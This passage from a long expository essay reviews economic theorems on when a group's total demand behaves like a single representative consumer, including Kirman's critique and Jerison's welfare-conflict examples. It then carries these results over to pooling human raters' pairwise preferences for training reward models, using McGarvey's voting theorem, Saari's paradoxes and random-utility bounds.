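Michael Jerison proved a converse in *Aggregation and pairwise aggregation of demand* (1984). If each pair of consumers has a representative for every choice of fixed income shares, all the consumers must have homothetic preferences. For one particular set of shares, consumers can have a representative without homothetic preferences. For example, people with identical preferences and equal incomes always have one, because they all buy the same things.

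A later paper helps to explain the role of homothetic preferences. If the price of bread rises slightly and a group gets just enough extra income to afford its old purchases, a group that acts like a single rational consumer will not buy more bread. But in a group with fixed income shares, the compensation is divided in proportion to people's incomes, not their bread purchases. People who spend a large part of their income on bread get too little, and the others get too much. If the people who get too little also spend more of each extra euro on bread than the others do, this mismatch reduces the group's bread purchases, as rationality requires. If they spend less of it on bread, the group may buy more.

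Whether a representative consumer exists therefore depends on the covariance between the share of income that people spend on a good and the share of an extra euro that they would spend on it. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) gives the general condition, using a matrix of these covariances for every pair of goods. With fixed income shares, a representative exists if the matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means that the mismatch never pushes purchases the wrong way for any combination of price changes. Under homothetic preferences the two shares are equal, so the matrix is an ordinary covariance matrix and always meets the condition. Under Gorman's condition everyone spends an extra euro in the same way, so every covariance is zero. Outside such special cases, small changes in preferences destroy the symmetry once there are three or more goods,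 and Jerison concludes that a typical economy of that size has no representative consumer.

Actual preferences are not homothetic, and assuming that they are can cause larger errors than ignoring the differences between households. Maes and Malhotra (2023), in *Robust Hicksian Welfare Analysis under Individual Heterogeneity*, used UK household data to estimate how much consumers lose when food or services become more expensive. A model in which households differed but all had homothetic preferences was off from the benchmark estimate by 32.4% for food and 34.6% for services. A model with a single consumer whose spending pattern could change with income was off by 1.4% for food and 25.5% for services.

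### A household that divides its income to maximise welfare

In 1956 Paul Samuelson removed the restriction on preferences by letting incomes respond to prices. His example is a family that pools its income and divides it so as to maximise the family's welfare, W(u₁, …, uₘ), which increases with each member's utility. Each member then spends her allowance as she likes. The family's total purchases are those of a single consumer who values a total bundle X at

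U(X) = the largest W(u₁(x₁), …, uₘ(xₘ)) for which x₁ + … + xₘ = X

U(X) is the most welfare the family can get by sharing out X. Choosing the best X the family can afford, and then dividing it in the best way, gives the same result as choosing the best allowances. Preferences need not be homothetic or alike, but the allowances have to keep changing. If only Ella needs a certain medicine and its price rises, the family may have to give her more money and everyone else less.

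Eisenberg's fixed shares are a special case. Suppose the family maximises Σₖ βₖ ln uₖ and everyone has homothetic preferences, so that an allowance of yₖ gives utility yₖ / Eₖ(p). The family's welfare is then

Σₖ βₖ ln yₖ − Σₖ βₖ ln Eₖ(p)

Prices appear only in the second sum, which doesn't depend on how the family divides its income. The first sum is largest when member k receives a fraction βₖ of the total, so this family would choose the same income shares at all prices.

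Samuelson's condition is plausible for some families but much less so for a country. Jerison notes that a typical rule for distributing income is not optimal for any social welfare function. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that a group can have a representative consumer even under such a rule. Having a representative is therefore no evidence that a group's income has been distributed well.

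Letting an economist choose the income distribution after the fact also makes a representative consumer too easy to find. In *Empirical Welfare Economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2022) consider a finite record of what each member of a group bought at various prices. Suppose each person's purchases are consistent with some utility function, and so are the group's totals. Suppose also that at least one person is small, meaning that her purchases on any occasion are less than the group's total on every occasion. Then there are always utility functions for the members and for a representative that fit the record and also work at every other price list and total income, as long as one may choose a suitable division of income each time. Finding such a representative therefore tells us little about the group without independent evidence about how income is divided.

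### Restrictions on the distribution of demand

Werner Hildenbrand took a different approach and asked only for a law of demand. This law says that prices and total purchases move in opposite directions on balance. If F(p) is what the group buys at prices p, then for any two different price lists p and q,

(p − q) · (F(p) − F(q)) < 0

As the previous section showed, a group with a fixed total income can violate the weak axiom only if this product is zero or positive. The law of demand therefore rules out violations like Ada and Ben's. But it doesn't guarantee a representative consumer, because with three or more goods total demand can satisfy the law and still fail the symmetry condition.

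A group can obey the law even if some of its members do not. To see how, take one good with price p and people who all have income y, and let q now stand for the amount that one of them buys. Maes and Malhotra (2024), in *Beyond the Mean*, start from the fact that a rational consumer who receives compensation for a price rise doesn't buy more of the good:

∂q/∂p + q · ∂q/∂y ≤ 0

The second term is half the rate at which q² rises with income. Averaging over people with the same income therefore gives

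∂(average q)/∂p ≤ −½ · ∂(average q²)/∂y

If q is the amount each person buys and the average of q² rises with income, average demand must fall when the price rises. Suppose everyone with an income of 100 buys four units, and at an income of 110 half of them would buy three and the other half six. The average of q² rises from 16 to 22.5. Some of the people who would buy three may buy more when the price rises, but the group as a whole buys less.

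*On the "Law of Demand"* (Hildenbrand, 1983) assumes that everyone has the same demand function, which satisfies the weak axiom, and that higher incomes are always rarer. The argument is simplest when incomes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. People with no income buy nothing, so q² starts at zero and can't end below it. The average rate of change of q² as income rises is therefore zero or positive across the whole population, even if q falls over part of the range. Any population in which higher incomes are always rarer is a mixture of even spreads with different maximums, so the same conclusion holds. *The Monotonicity of Individual and Market Demand* (Quah, 2000) extended this result.

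Hildenbrand himself rejected both assumptions as descriptions of real households. In *On the Empirical Evidence of Microeconomic Demand Theory* (Hildenbrand, 1993), he showed that households do not share one demand function, and that very low incomes are less common than slightly higher ones. He replaced the assumptions with the hypothesis that purchases vary more among richer households than among poorer ones, which survey data can test. For several goods, this means that a certain matrix has only positive eigenvalues. He estimated the smallest eigenvalue from British surveys for each year from 1968 to 1984, with nine categories of goods, and from three French surveys, with fourteen. Its confidence interval was entirely above zero every time.

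This is good evidence about spread, but deriving the law of demand from it takes another assumption. The surveys compare rich households with poor ones, whereas the theory is about what the same households would do with a little more money. In *Empirical Evidence on the Law of Demand*, Jerison, Hildenbrand and Hardle (1991) use an assumption they call metonymy, which concerns how households' characteristics are distributed. The choice of categories could also matter. If only poorer households buy some narrowly defined good, purchases of it may become less spread out as incomes rise, but Jerison reports that French data still fit the hypothesis with 60 categories.

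The law of demand is harder to obtain when people's incomes depend on prices, as when they live by selling what they own. In *The Law of Demand When Income Is Price Dependent*, Quah (1997) assumes that preferences are sufficiently varied, which makes total demand approximately linear in income and ensures that it satisfies a restricted form of the law. This variety partly substitutes for the similarity between people that Gorman's condition requires. Giraud and Quah, in *Heterotic Models of Aggregate Demand*, describe how a suitable mix of consumers can make market demand approximately Cobb-Douglas when individual demand is not. Diversity is therefore compatible with good aggregate behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, because the result depends on how people differ.

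### Averages of utility functions

Many economic models assume a single agent instead of adding up individual demands. The agent's utility function V(x, a) has a familiar form, where x is an outcome and a is a personal characteristic such as risk aversion. Jackson and Yariv asked when such an agent could represent a population whose members have utilities of the same form but different values of a. They proved one theorem for private goods, where each person receives her own allocation, and another for common alternatives, where everyone gets the same outcome, such as a policy or one model's behaviour.

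For private goods, they require that the weighted average of people's utilities equal the representative's utility from the average allocation:

Σᵢ λᵢ V(xᵢ, aᵢ) = V(Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ, ā)

The weights λᵢ add up to one, none of them equals one, and ā is the representative's characteristic. The equation has to hold for all allocations. Their theorem says that this is possible only if

V(x, a) = c · x + h(a)

with the same c for everyone. Utility must be linear in the allocation, and personal characteristics can only add a constant. Gorman's argument about moving a euro explains why. If Ella and Finn have equal weights, moving a unit of bread from Finn to Ella leaves the average allocation unchanged. Her gain must then equal his loss however much bread each of them already has, so an extra loaf can never be worth more to a hungry person than to a full one.

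This requirement is stricter than Samuelson's. His family's utility has to match the representative's only when the family divides goods optimally, whereas Jackson and Yariv's equation must also hold when goods are divided badly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a representative consumer for a family that divides goods optimally. It does apply to models that treat average consumption as if the way consumption is distributed didn't matter.

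With common alternatives there is only one x, and the equation becomes

Σᵢ λᵢ V(x, aᵢ) = V(x, ā)

Jackson and Yariv let a range continuously from 0 to 1 and assume that, for at least one alternative, utility always rises or always falls with a. They ask for one set of weights that gives a representative for every combination of characteristics. The theorem says that one exists if and only if

V(x, a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x)

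where h always rises or always falls. For example, x could be the size of a public park, f(x) the pleasure of using it and g(x) the burden of the tax that pays for it, which counts as a negative number. Residents may differ in how heavily they weigh the pleasure but not in anything else. Averaging their utilities averages those weights, and the result is the utility of another possible resident.

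If we treat each utility function as a point, the points trace a path as a varies, and the representative has to lie on that path. The average of any two points on the path is also on it only if the path is straight, as it is for h(a)f(x) + g(x). Most families of utility functions that economists use trace curves.

Aversion to risk is Jackson and Yariv's main example. Suppose that a person's utility from a shared reward x is

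V(x, a) = (x^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a), with a between 0 and 1

The number a is her relative risk aversion, which measures how much she dislikes gambling with a given percentage of the reward. For each person it is the same at every level of reward. For the weighted average of the group's utilities, it is

Σᵢ λᵢaᵢx^(−aᵢ) / Σᵢ λᵢx^(−aᵢ)

which depends on x unless everyone has the same a. Take two people with equal weights, one with a = 0.2 and the other with a = 0.8. Their average has a risk aversion of 0.5 when the reward is 1, about 0.24 when it is 100 and about 0.76 when it is 0.01. The average agent is bold when rewards are large and cautious when they are small, although neither person changes in this way. An economist who gave the representative a constant risk aversion of 0.5 would therefore misjudge most gambles.

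The average in this example is still a utility function, since it gives each reward one number and ranks all rewards and gambles consistently. As Jackson and Yariv remark, a weighted average of concave functions is always concave. So if the representative may have any concave utility function, one always exists for common alternatives, though it may look quite unlike the individuals' functions. The theorem rules out only a representative from the same narrow family as the individuals. A weighted sum of utilities over common alternatives is a utility function whatever the individual utilities are, whereas the sum of consumers' demands need not be the demand of any single consumer.

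However, such a sum combines utilities rather than choices, and the two can give different results. Suppose each of the three groups of raters in the Condorcet cycle assigns 2 to its favourite response, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Every response then has a total of 3, although the raters split two to one on every pair.

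## Why a representative consumer can misrepresent everyone

Macroeconomists often assume a representative consumer without checking that the conditions for one hold. In his 1992 article, Kirman gave four objections to this practice. First, nothing guarantees that a representative consumer exists. Second, one whose choices match the total choices of real consumers today may not match them after a policy change. Third, even one whose choices always match the totals may prefer a situation that every real consumer thinks is worse. Fourth, when a representative-consumer model fails a test, the assumption of a single agent may be wrong rather than the theory of behaviour.

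### No guarantee in either direction

The first objection rests on Debreu's theorem and on how restrictive the known conditions for a representative consumer are. Kirman adds that a group can behave like a rational consumer even when its members do not, so we also cannot infer from the group's behaviour that its members are rational. Suppose a million shoppers have equal incomes and each spends a random share on bread, with every share from nothing to everything equally likely. Together they spend almost exactly half of their money on bread, whatever the prices. One consumer with Cobb-Douglas preferences would do the same, though none of the shoppers is maximising anything. Kirman cites Jean-Michel Grandmont's similar result that if people's demands are varied enough and everyone keeps to a budget, the market has a unique and stable equilibrium.

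A single agent also has nobody to trade with, so Kirman thought such models were unsuited to studying unemployment, which he saw as a failure of coordination between people. His three other objections also apply when macroeconomists study different questions, such as how a policy affects total consumption.

### When a policy changes the representative

Kirman's main example of the second objection comes from Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe's 1991 study of margin requirements. These rules make investors pay for a minimum fraction of their shares with their own money, and some people had suggested that they would make share prices less volatile. In Kupiec and Sharpe's model, the economy has a representative investor both before and after the rule. But the rule constrains only some investors, so the new representative differs from the old one, and anyone who had studied the rule's effect on the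 old one would have reached the wrong conclusion.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two investors have 100 each. The bold one borrows 50 from the cautious one and holds 150 in shares, while the cautious one holds 50. Together they have 200 and hold 200 in shares, so their representative doesn't borrow. Now the government requires investors to pay for at least 80% of their shares with their own money. The representative already pays for all its shares with its own money, so the model predicts no effect. But the bold investor can now hold at most 125, so at the old share price, total demand falls from 200 to 175.

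Kirman also criticises the common shortcut of observing one equilibrium and inventing a consumer who would have chosen the group's total consumption at those prices. Such a consumer always exists if the market is competitive and efficient, but is only guaranteed to match the group at that equilibrium, and may choose differently from the group after a policy change.

### A price rise that hurts both consumers and pleases their representative

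The third objection applies even when the representative's purchases match the group's at every price list and every total income. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example of a conflict between the representative and the real consumers in 1984. That conflict was small, and a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have removed it. He constructed a much larger one in his 1997 paper.

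Call his two consumers Gita and Hal. They always have equal incomes, which start at 1 each. Milk costs 1 throughout, and the price of bread, p, rises from 1 to 2. Jerison begins with homothetic preferences. Gita spends about 81% of her income on bread at any price, and Hal wants three loaves with each unit of milk. To stay as well off as they were at the start, they need these incomes:

Gita: p^0.807

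Hal: (p + 1/3) / (4/3)

When p reaches 2, both formulas give 1.75. In between, Gita needs slightly more than Hal. For example, at p = 1.5 she needs 1.387 and he needs 1.375. With homothetic preferences and fixed income shares, the pair has a representative consumer, who also needs 1.75 when p reaches 2.

Jerison then changes how the two behave when they are worse off than at the start. If Gita's income is 1% less than she needs to stay as well off as at the start, she buys 63% less bread than she otherwise would. With the same shortfall, Hal buys 43% less. With larger shortfalls, both buy almost no bread. When they are at least as well off as at the start, they behave as before, so each still needs 1.75 to make up for the doubled price. Jerison checked numerically that the pair still has a representative.

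We can calculate the compensation this representative needs by raising the price of bread in small steps. When bread goes up by a cent, someone who buys 100 loaves needs about 100 cents more, so the compensation for each step depends on how much bread the person is buying. For the representative, that amount is the pair's average purchase.

Suppose Gita and Hal each receive the income that the representative needs at every step. Gita needs a little more, so she soon falls short and buys less bread. Average purchases drop, which makes the next payment smaller. By the time the price has risen by about an eighth, the payments are too small for Hal too, and he cuts back. Before long neither buys much bread, and a consumer who buys almost no bread needs almost no compensation when its price rises further, so the income the representative needs levels off at about 1.12.

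Now the price of bread doubles and both incomes rise by 50%. The representative needs only 12% more income to be as well off as before, so it prefers the new situation. Gita and Hal each need 75% more, so both prefer the old one.

On a graph with the price of bread on the horizontal axis and income on the vertical axis, Gita's and Hal's indifference curves both start at (1, 1), separate slightly and meet again at (2, 1.75). The representative's curve first runs between theirs, then drops below both and ends at about (2, 1.12). The example depends on the gap between Gita's and Hal's curves. Jerison had proved in 1984 that if prices and incomes can move from one situation to another without changing anyone's utility along the way, the representative is also indifferent between the two situations. Gita and Hal have no such path, because at bread prices between 1 and 2 no common income leaves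 both exactly as well off as before.

Kirman illustrates his objection with a diagram of two people whose representative also ranks two situations the opposite way from both of them. Jerison points out that this representative matches the pair's combined purchases only in those two situations, so it isn't a representative consumer in the full sense. Kirman's conclusion still holds, because Gita and Hal's representative matches their combined purchases in every situation.

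### Predicting choices and measuring welfare

Economists call a representative consumer "positive" if it reproduces a group's total purchases, and "normative" if its preferences also measure the group's welfare. Gita and Hal's representative is only positive. Similarly, a reward function can reproduce raters' choices and still measure their welfare poorly.

Dow and Werlang (1986), in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*, prove that a representative's utility can rise when every real consumer becomes worse off. They also prove that if this never happens in an economy, some social welfare function, which they construct, agrees with the representative's preferences. Jerison notes that their example of a conflict is larger than his own from 1984 but fragile, because it requires people's incomes to jump suddenly as prices change. He adds that a government may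 not share the values in their welfare function, so even a representative who never opposes what consumers unanimously prefer may be a poor guide to policy.

Maes and Malhotra use a stricter standard that data can test. They ask whether the representative responds to a compensated price change as the group's members do on average. Take one good with price p, and suppose everyone has the same income y. Let m be the average amount people buy and s the average of its square. The members' average response to a small compensated price rise is

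∂m/∂p + ½ · ∂s/∂y

while the representative's response is

∂m/∂p + m · ∂m/∂y

The first minus the second is half the rate at which the variance of purchases, s − m², rises with income. The representative therefore passes only if purchases are exactly as spread out among richer people as among poorer people. If the variance rises with income, the representative seems more willing to give up the good than people are, and needs too little compensation when the good's price rises.

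Ella and Finn, who have equal incomes and spend 20% and 80% of them on bread, fail this test. Their representative spends half of their combined income on bread. If the price of bread doubles, Ella needs 14.9% more income to stay as well off and Finn needs 74.1% more, an average of 44.5%, but their representative needs only 41.4% more. Yet this representative can never disagree with both of them, because dividing income equally maximises one particular measure of their welfare.

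The two standards can even conflict. According to Jerison's *Optimal Income Distribution Rules and Representative Consumers*, if people receive fixed shares of income and those shares are optimal, their purchases must become more dispersed as total income rises. Maes and Malhotra's test requires the dispersion to stay the same. Hildenbrand's survey results point to increasing dispersion, so a representative consumer for real households would probably fail their test. Someone with only totals can't check this, because the test requires the variance of purchases across people.

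### What a failed test rejects

A representative-agent model combines a theory of how individuals behave with the assumption that the group behaves like one individual. If the model makes a false prediction, the failure doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Kirman applies this to work by Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton, who in the early 1980s rejected a predicted relationship between consumption and asset prices. The consumer in their model had constant relative risk aversion. As Jackson and Yariv's example of shared rewards showed, an average of people who each have constant risk aversion need not have it. The theory could therefore be right about every person even if it fails for the single consumer.

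Another of Kirman's cases concerns the permanent income hypothesis, which holds that people base their spending on the income they expect in the long run, so they respond strongly to changes they think will last and weakly to temporary ones. Total labour income in the United States is close to a random walk, so changes in it tend to last. Under the hypothesis, a single consumer with that income should adjust spending by about as much as its income changes, but actual consumption is much smoother. Many economists took this "excess smoothness" as evidence against the hypothesis.

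Danny Quah showed that the single-consumer model can always be made to fit the data by assuming a suitable split of each income change into lasting and temporary parts. Without evidence that people see their income that way, the split is arbitrary. Richard Clarida instead modeled people of different ages who all follow the permanent income hypothesis and save for retirement. Their total consumption responds to income about as smoothly as the real total does. The assumption of a single consumer may therefore have created the puzzle, although Clarida's model doesn't prove it.

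Marco Lippi found a similar problem with delays. He showed that total spending can depend on income from indefinitely far back even when people with different incomes respond only to the current period and the one before it. An estimated equation for British consumption had this long dependence on past income, which had seemed to require a consumer who solves a complicated planning problem.

### The case for keeping it, and what replaced it

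Kirman concluded that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". The usual defence is convenience. Arthur Lewbel, an economist who studied when representative agents exist, admitted in a passage Kirman quotes that most macroeconomic uses of them were illegitimate, but predicted that these uses would continue because they make the work so much simpler. Kirman compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

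A better defence is that the errors may be small. Jerison notes that total purchases over time rarely violate the strong axiom, so the limited data often fit a single consumer. This is weak support, partly because incomes usually grow. A later year's purchases can contradict an earlier year's only if people could have afforded the later purchases in the earlier year, and when incomes grow they often could not.

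Jerison also shows that there is a limit to how badly a representative can misjudge welfare. Suppose everyone prefers situation B to situation A. At A's prices, each person's purchases in B must cost more than her income in A, or she would have bought them. The group's total purchases in B must therefore cost more than its total income in A. So if the representative chooses A when B's total would have cost less than that income, at least one real person prefers A too. Conflicts like Gita and Hal's can arise only when this cost comparison doesn't settle which situation the representative prefers. For example, if the representative always spends half of its income on each of two goods and one price doubles, any total income that leaves everyone exactly as well off as before is within about 6% of what the representative needs to be as well off as before.

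This limit doesn't apply to Gita and Hal's representative, because Gita and Hal have unusual preferences and buy less milk when they become richer. Macroeconomists' models normally give the representative homothetic preferences, which leave much less room for conflict. Robert Lucas calculated in 1987 that such a consumer would give up 42% of initial consumption to raise its growth from 3% to 6% a year. Jerison looked for preferences that would make this kind of comparison as misleading as possible, and the income the representative needed was still within 3.4% of what the real consumers needed, so a conflict between them doesn't explain Lucas's large figure. But this result assumes that a representative exists, and Jerison adds that its preferences give more weight to richer people, who consume more.

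The third objection does not apply to some types of model. *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory* (Dubé, Joo and Kim, 2022) shows that the representative consumer is always normative in a broad class of models in which consumers with random differences in taste choose among products.

Since the 1990s, macroeconomists have increasingly used computers to model many different households. Some of the results supported using a representative consumer. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith simulated households with unequal wealth and a risk of unemployment, and found that average wealth was almost enough to predict how the economy would move. All but the poorest households saved nearly the same fraction of an extra dollar, so Gorman's condition held approximately.

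The shortcut does worse when many households have little wealth and spend extra income quickly. DelCanto (2019), a thesis on aggregation, reports that a representative agent spends about 4% of an unexpected payment within a year, while empirical estimates are between 20% and 50%. An economist using that agent would badly underestimate how much a tax rebate raises spending. When a central bank cuts interest rates, a representative agent responds mainly by saving less and spending sooner. In a 2018 model by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante, most of the extra spending instead comes from households whose incomes rise as the economy expands.

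These models no longer provide a single utility function for ranking policies. If a policy helps some households and harms others, economists have to decide how much weight to give each household's gain or loss. They can avoid choosing weights by calculating what resources would be left over after fully compensating everyone who lost, but a surplus doesn't mean that anyone will actually compensate them.

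## Whether the theorems carry over from markets to raters

Raters differ from consumers in almost every respect that the market theorems rely on.

| | Exchange economy | Pooled comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| What a person chooses | The best bundle she can afford | The better of two responses |
| What changes between choices | Prices, and with them her wealth | The pair of responses |
| What the totals record | Quantities of each good | The share of raters who chose each response |
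| What one person can add to a total | A purchase or sale of almost any size | One vote |
| Who gets the result | Each consumer gets her own bundle | Everyone gets the same model |

Debreu's theorem doesn't apply directly to raters, because it matches a function of prices and raters face no prices. Its proof also multiplies each consumer's trade by whatever positive factor the total requires, but a rater can't cast eleven votes on one pair and two on the next.

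Even the weak axiom means something different for raters. When only two responses are available, it requires only that the same one be chosen each time. A majority always does this, apart from ties, so majority choices can be inconsistent only across three or more responses. In the market example, Ada and Ben's combined choices were inconsistent with only two goods.

Elections are a closer comparison, but still an imperfect one. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that voters usually rank a short, fixed list of candidates, while each rater sees a few pairs from an unlimited supply of responses. The reward function must also score responses that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig separate the problem of generalising to new responses from that of combining conflicting preferences, and note that RLHF researchers have worked almost entirely on the first.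 The results below concern the second. They assume that the list of responses is fixed and that raters from the same population judge every pair.

### Any pattern of majorities

The nearest counterpart to Debreu's theorem is one that David McGarvey proved two decades earlier, in 1953. He showed that however we pick a winner for each pair of options, some group of voters, each with a consistent ranking, will produce exactly those majority winners, no matter how many cycles they form.

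His construction uses two voters for each pair. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives the rankings. To make a beat b when the other options are c and d, add these two voters:

- a, then b, then c, then d
- d, then c, then a, then b

Suppose two voters both rank a above b but disagree about every other pair of options, so their votes on those other pairs cancel out. Adding two such voters for each pair of options sets each majority separately and takes n(n − 1) voters for n options. For a cycle among three options, this method uses six voters. Their rankings are those of the three groups of raters in the opening example, with two voters holding each ranking.

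The majorities can be very thin. With ten options, the construction uses 90 voters, and every winner gets 46 votes to the loser's 44. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) reviews an extension by Bernard Debord, who showed that the winning margins, counted in votes, can be any numbers as long as they are all even or all odd.

Debreu needed as many consumers as goods, and a small group of voters similarly can't produce every pattern once there are enough options. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. It shows that five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve options, and it gives examples of patterns on 22 options that five voters can't produce. Developers usually compare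 only a handful of responses to each prompt, so even a few raters could in principle produce any pattern among those responses.

A reward function can score the majority's choice higher in every pair of responses only if the pattern of majority preferences has no cycles. Five responses allow 1,024 patterns, and only 120 have no cycles. Like Debreu's theorem, McGarvey's shows only that the consistency of individuals doesn't rule out the other 904. It doesn't show that real raters often produce them.

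### Why markets and votes behave alike

In *The Aggregate Excess Demand Function and Other Aggregation Procedures* (1990, published in a journal in 1992), Donald Saari argued that the two results have a common cause. He began by strengthening the market theorem. Suppose some goods may be taken off the market. For each set of two or more goods that might remain, choose any function that meets the conditions of Debreu's theorem. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, there is a single economy whose excess demand matches the chosen function for whichever set is on sale. As in Debreu's theorem, the match holds at prices above some small ε.

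Ten goods can form 1,013 different sets of two or more, and the demand functions for these sets need not be related. Saari's *"Mathematical Social Sciences;" An Oxymoron?* gives the example of a market where prices settle down when beer, pretzels and cheese are all on sale, but fluctuate chaotically when only beer and pretzels are. An economist who knew the demand for all three goods at every price could not predict what would happen if cheese were no longer sold.

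The result of a vote can change just as sharply when an option drops out. In another of Saari's examples, fifteen people choose a drink. Six rank milk first, then wine, then beer. Five rank beer first, then wine, then milk. Four rank wine first, then beer, then milk. If each person votes for their favourite, milk gets six votes, beer five and wine four. If any one drink is removed and they vote between the other two, wine beats beer by 10 to 5 and both beat milk by 9 to 6, which reverses the order.

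Suppose a developer fitted rewards to these people's choices using a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists, in which an option's chance of being picked is proportional to e raised to its reward. Fitting the model to their favourites would put milk's reward ln(6/4), or about 0.41, above wine's. Fitting it only to the vote between milk and wine would put milk's reward ln(9/6), also about 0.41, below wine's. The only difference between the two cases is whether beer was on the list.

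Saari's second theorem concerns elections in which voters judge candidates on several issues. The group's ranking on one set of issues need not be related to its ranking on another. The same can happen with raters. Suppose Ann thinks response x is better than y in both accuracy and tone. Bo thinks x is slightly more accurate but y has a much better tone. Cy thinks x has a slightly better tone but y is much more accurate. A majority prefers x on accuracy, and another majority prefers it on tone, but y wins the overall vote because Bo and Cy both prefer it overall.

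In Saari's explanation, markets and elections are both rules that turn a list of individual preferences into an outcome for the group. If the outcome responds to each person's preferences, changing who is in the group can move it in many directions, and these movements can add up to almost anything. Each of Debreu's consumers pushes total demand in a different direction, and each of McGarvey's pairs of voters shifts the vote margin between two candidates without changing any other margin. A rational person's choices in different situations are connected, but the connection differs from person to person and can disappear when many people's choices are combined.

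Averages can mislead for the same reason. In Saari's example of Simpson's paradox, one group's success rate rises from 1/3 to 3/8 and another's from 11/24 to 1/2, but the overall rate falls from 13/30 to 12/30 because the weaker group has grown. Saari reports that this affected 70 schools in the first year of a Californian programme that rewarded improvement. Similarly, a new language model could have a higher win rate than its predecessor in every group of raters but a lower one overall, if the mix of raters had changed.

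### What pooled frequencies cannot do

McGarvey's theorem is about which option wins each pair. It doesn't extend to the size of the majorities, which is limited because each rater has only one vote on each pair.

A random utility model describes choice frequencies as the result of drawing a utility function at random and choosing the option with the highest utility. When there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two, only the rankings matter. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) define the model as a population in which each ranking has some share. How often x is chosen from a list is then the total share of the rankings that put x above everything else on that list. A pool of raters who each follow a fixed ranking fits this description exactly.

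Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who choose a over b, and take any single ranking of a, b and c. It can place a above b and b above c, but then it can't also place c above a. So at most two of these three statements are true for any rater, and averaging over raters gives

p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) ≤ 2

In the opening example each term is 2/3, so the sum is exactly at the bound. Win rates of 70% around the cycle would add up to 2.1, so no population of consistent raters could produce them. The bound also sets a minimum number of voters for the margins in Debord's theorem. For each option in a three-way cycle to beat the next by 100 votes, at least 300 people must vote on each pair.

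Pooled choice is therefore less arbitrary than market demand, which doesn't have to satisfy any comparable inequality. Brown and Matzkin found a similar difference when they added individual incomes to market data. In both cases, an observer who knows how much each person can contribute to a total can rule out some totals.

The bound still holds when raters make random mistakes if each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with her own rewards, because that model is itself a random utility model. But the bound can fail if different raters judge different pairs. Suppose developers showed a and b only to people who prefer a, b and c only to people who prefer b, and c and a only to people who prefer c. The three frequencies would then add up to 3. Dai and Fleisig note that RLHF doesn't guarantee which raters see which responses. A sum above 2 in real data could therefore come from inconsistent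 raters, from the way developers assigned the pairs, or from chance in a small sample.

According to *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta, 2024), for up to five options, some population of rankings produces the frequencies exactly when every set of three options satisfies the bound in both directions around the cycle. With six or more options, satisfying the bound is no longer enough. The paper states the bound in an equivalent form, the triangle inequality p(a, c) ≤ p(a, b) + p(b, c).

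To see how it can fail, suppose that each of three writers submits a plain and a polished version of an answer. Every rater prefers each polished version to the other two writers' plain versions, and raters split evenly on all other pairs. No set of three answers violates the bound. But a rater who prefers the first writer's plain version to the polished one must rank the second writer's polished version above the first writer's plain one, and the first writer's polished version above the second writer's plain one. She therefore prefers the second writer's polished version to the plain one, and likewise for the third writer. So each rater can prefer the plain version for at most one writer. An even split for all three writers would require raters to prefer the plain version for an average of one and a half writers, so no population of consistent raters can produce these frequencies.

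Since the 1950s, researchers have looked for a short list of conditions that works for any number of options, and Totschnig and colleagues described the problem as still open. Chang and colleagues proved that deciding whether given frequencies fit a random utility model is NP-hard, even when the data contain only pairwise comparisons. Unless P equals NP, no method can decide this quickly in every case.

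Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that, when people choose from every possible list, a set of fixed rankings can explain their choices if and only if the choices satisfy a set of inequalities proposed by Block and Marschak. Each inequality requires that the size of some group of people not be negative. At Saari's party, wine is the favourite of 4 people out of 15 when all three drinks are available, and of 9 when beer runs out. The difference is the 5 people who like beer best and wine second. If wine had lost supporters when beer ran out, that group would have had a negative size, and no set of fixed rankings could have explained the choices.

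Language models that stand in for raters can fail such tests. Chang and colleagues tested two, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and found that neither's choices fit any random utility model, though DeepSeek's came closer. A developer who replaces raters with a language model may therefore get choices that no population of consistent people would make.

### A single agent who chooses lotteries

No reward function alone can reproduce the choices of the three groups, but a single agent can if it chooses lotteries over responses and incurs a penalty that depends on the lottery.

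Suppose response i gives a rater utility μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the same for everyone and εᵢ varies between raters. Each rater picks the response with the highest utility for her. A planner who assigns one response to each rater maximizes average utility by giving each rater her own pick.

The planner could also reach this result in two steps, first fixing the share xᵢ of raters who receive each response and then deciding who receives which. The common part of utility depends only on the shares, so the most that the planner can achieve with shares x is

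Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ + G(x)

where G(x) is the highest average of the individual parts that those shares allow. The raters' own picks are the best possible allocation, so the shares they produce must maximise this expression. Write V(x) for −G(x) and treat x as a lottery. Pooled choices are then those of one agent who maximises

Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ − V(x)

which is expected utility minus a cost. The cost is convex because the planner can always blend two allocations. The blend has the average of their shares and the average of their utilities, so the best allocation with those shares is at least as good.

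This is Samuelson's argument about the family, with responses in place of goods. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2015) credits the general result to Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm, who proved it in 2002 for individual parts that vary continuously.

Other researchers derive the cost from the surplus function W(μ), which is the average utility that raters get from their own picks. If μᵢ rises slightly, only the raters who pick response i gain, so W rises at a rate equal to the share who pick it. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) traces this relation to work from the 1970s. The cost V(x) is the largest value of Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ − W(μ) over all μ. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) calls −V a generalised entropy.

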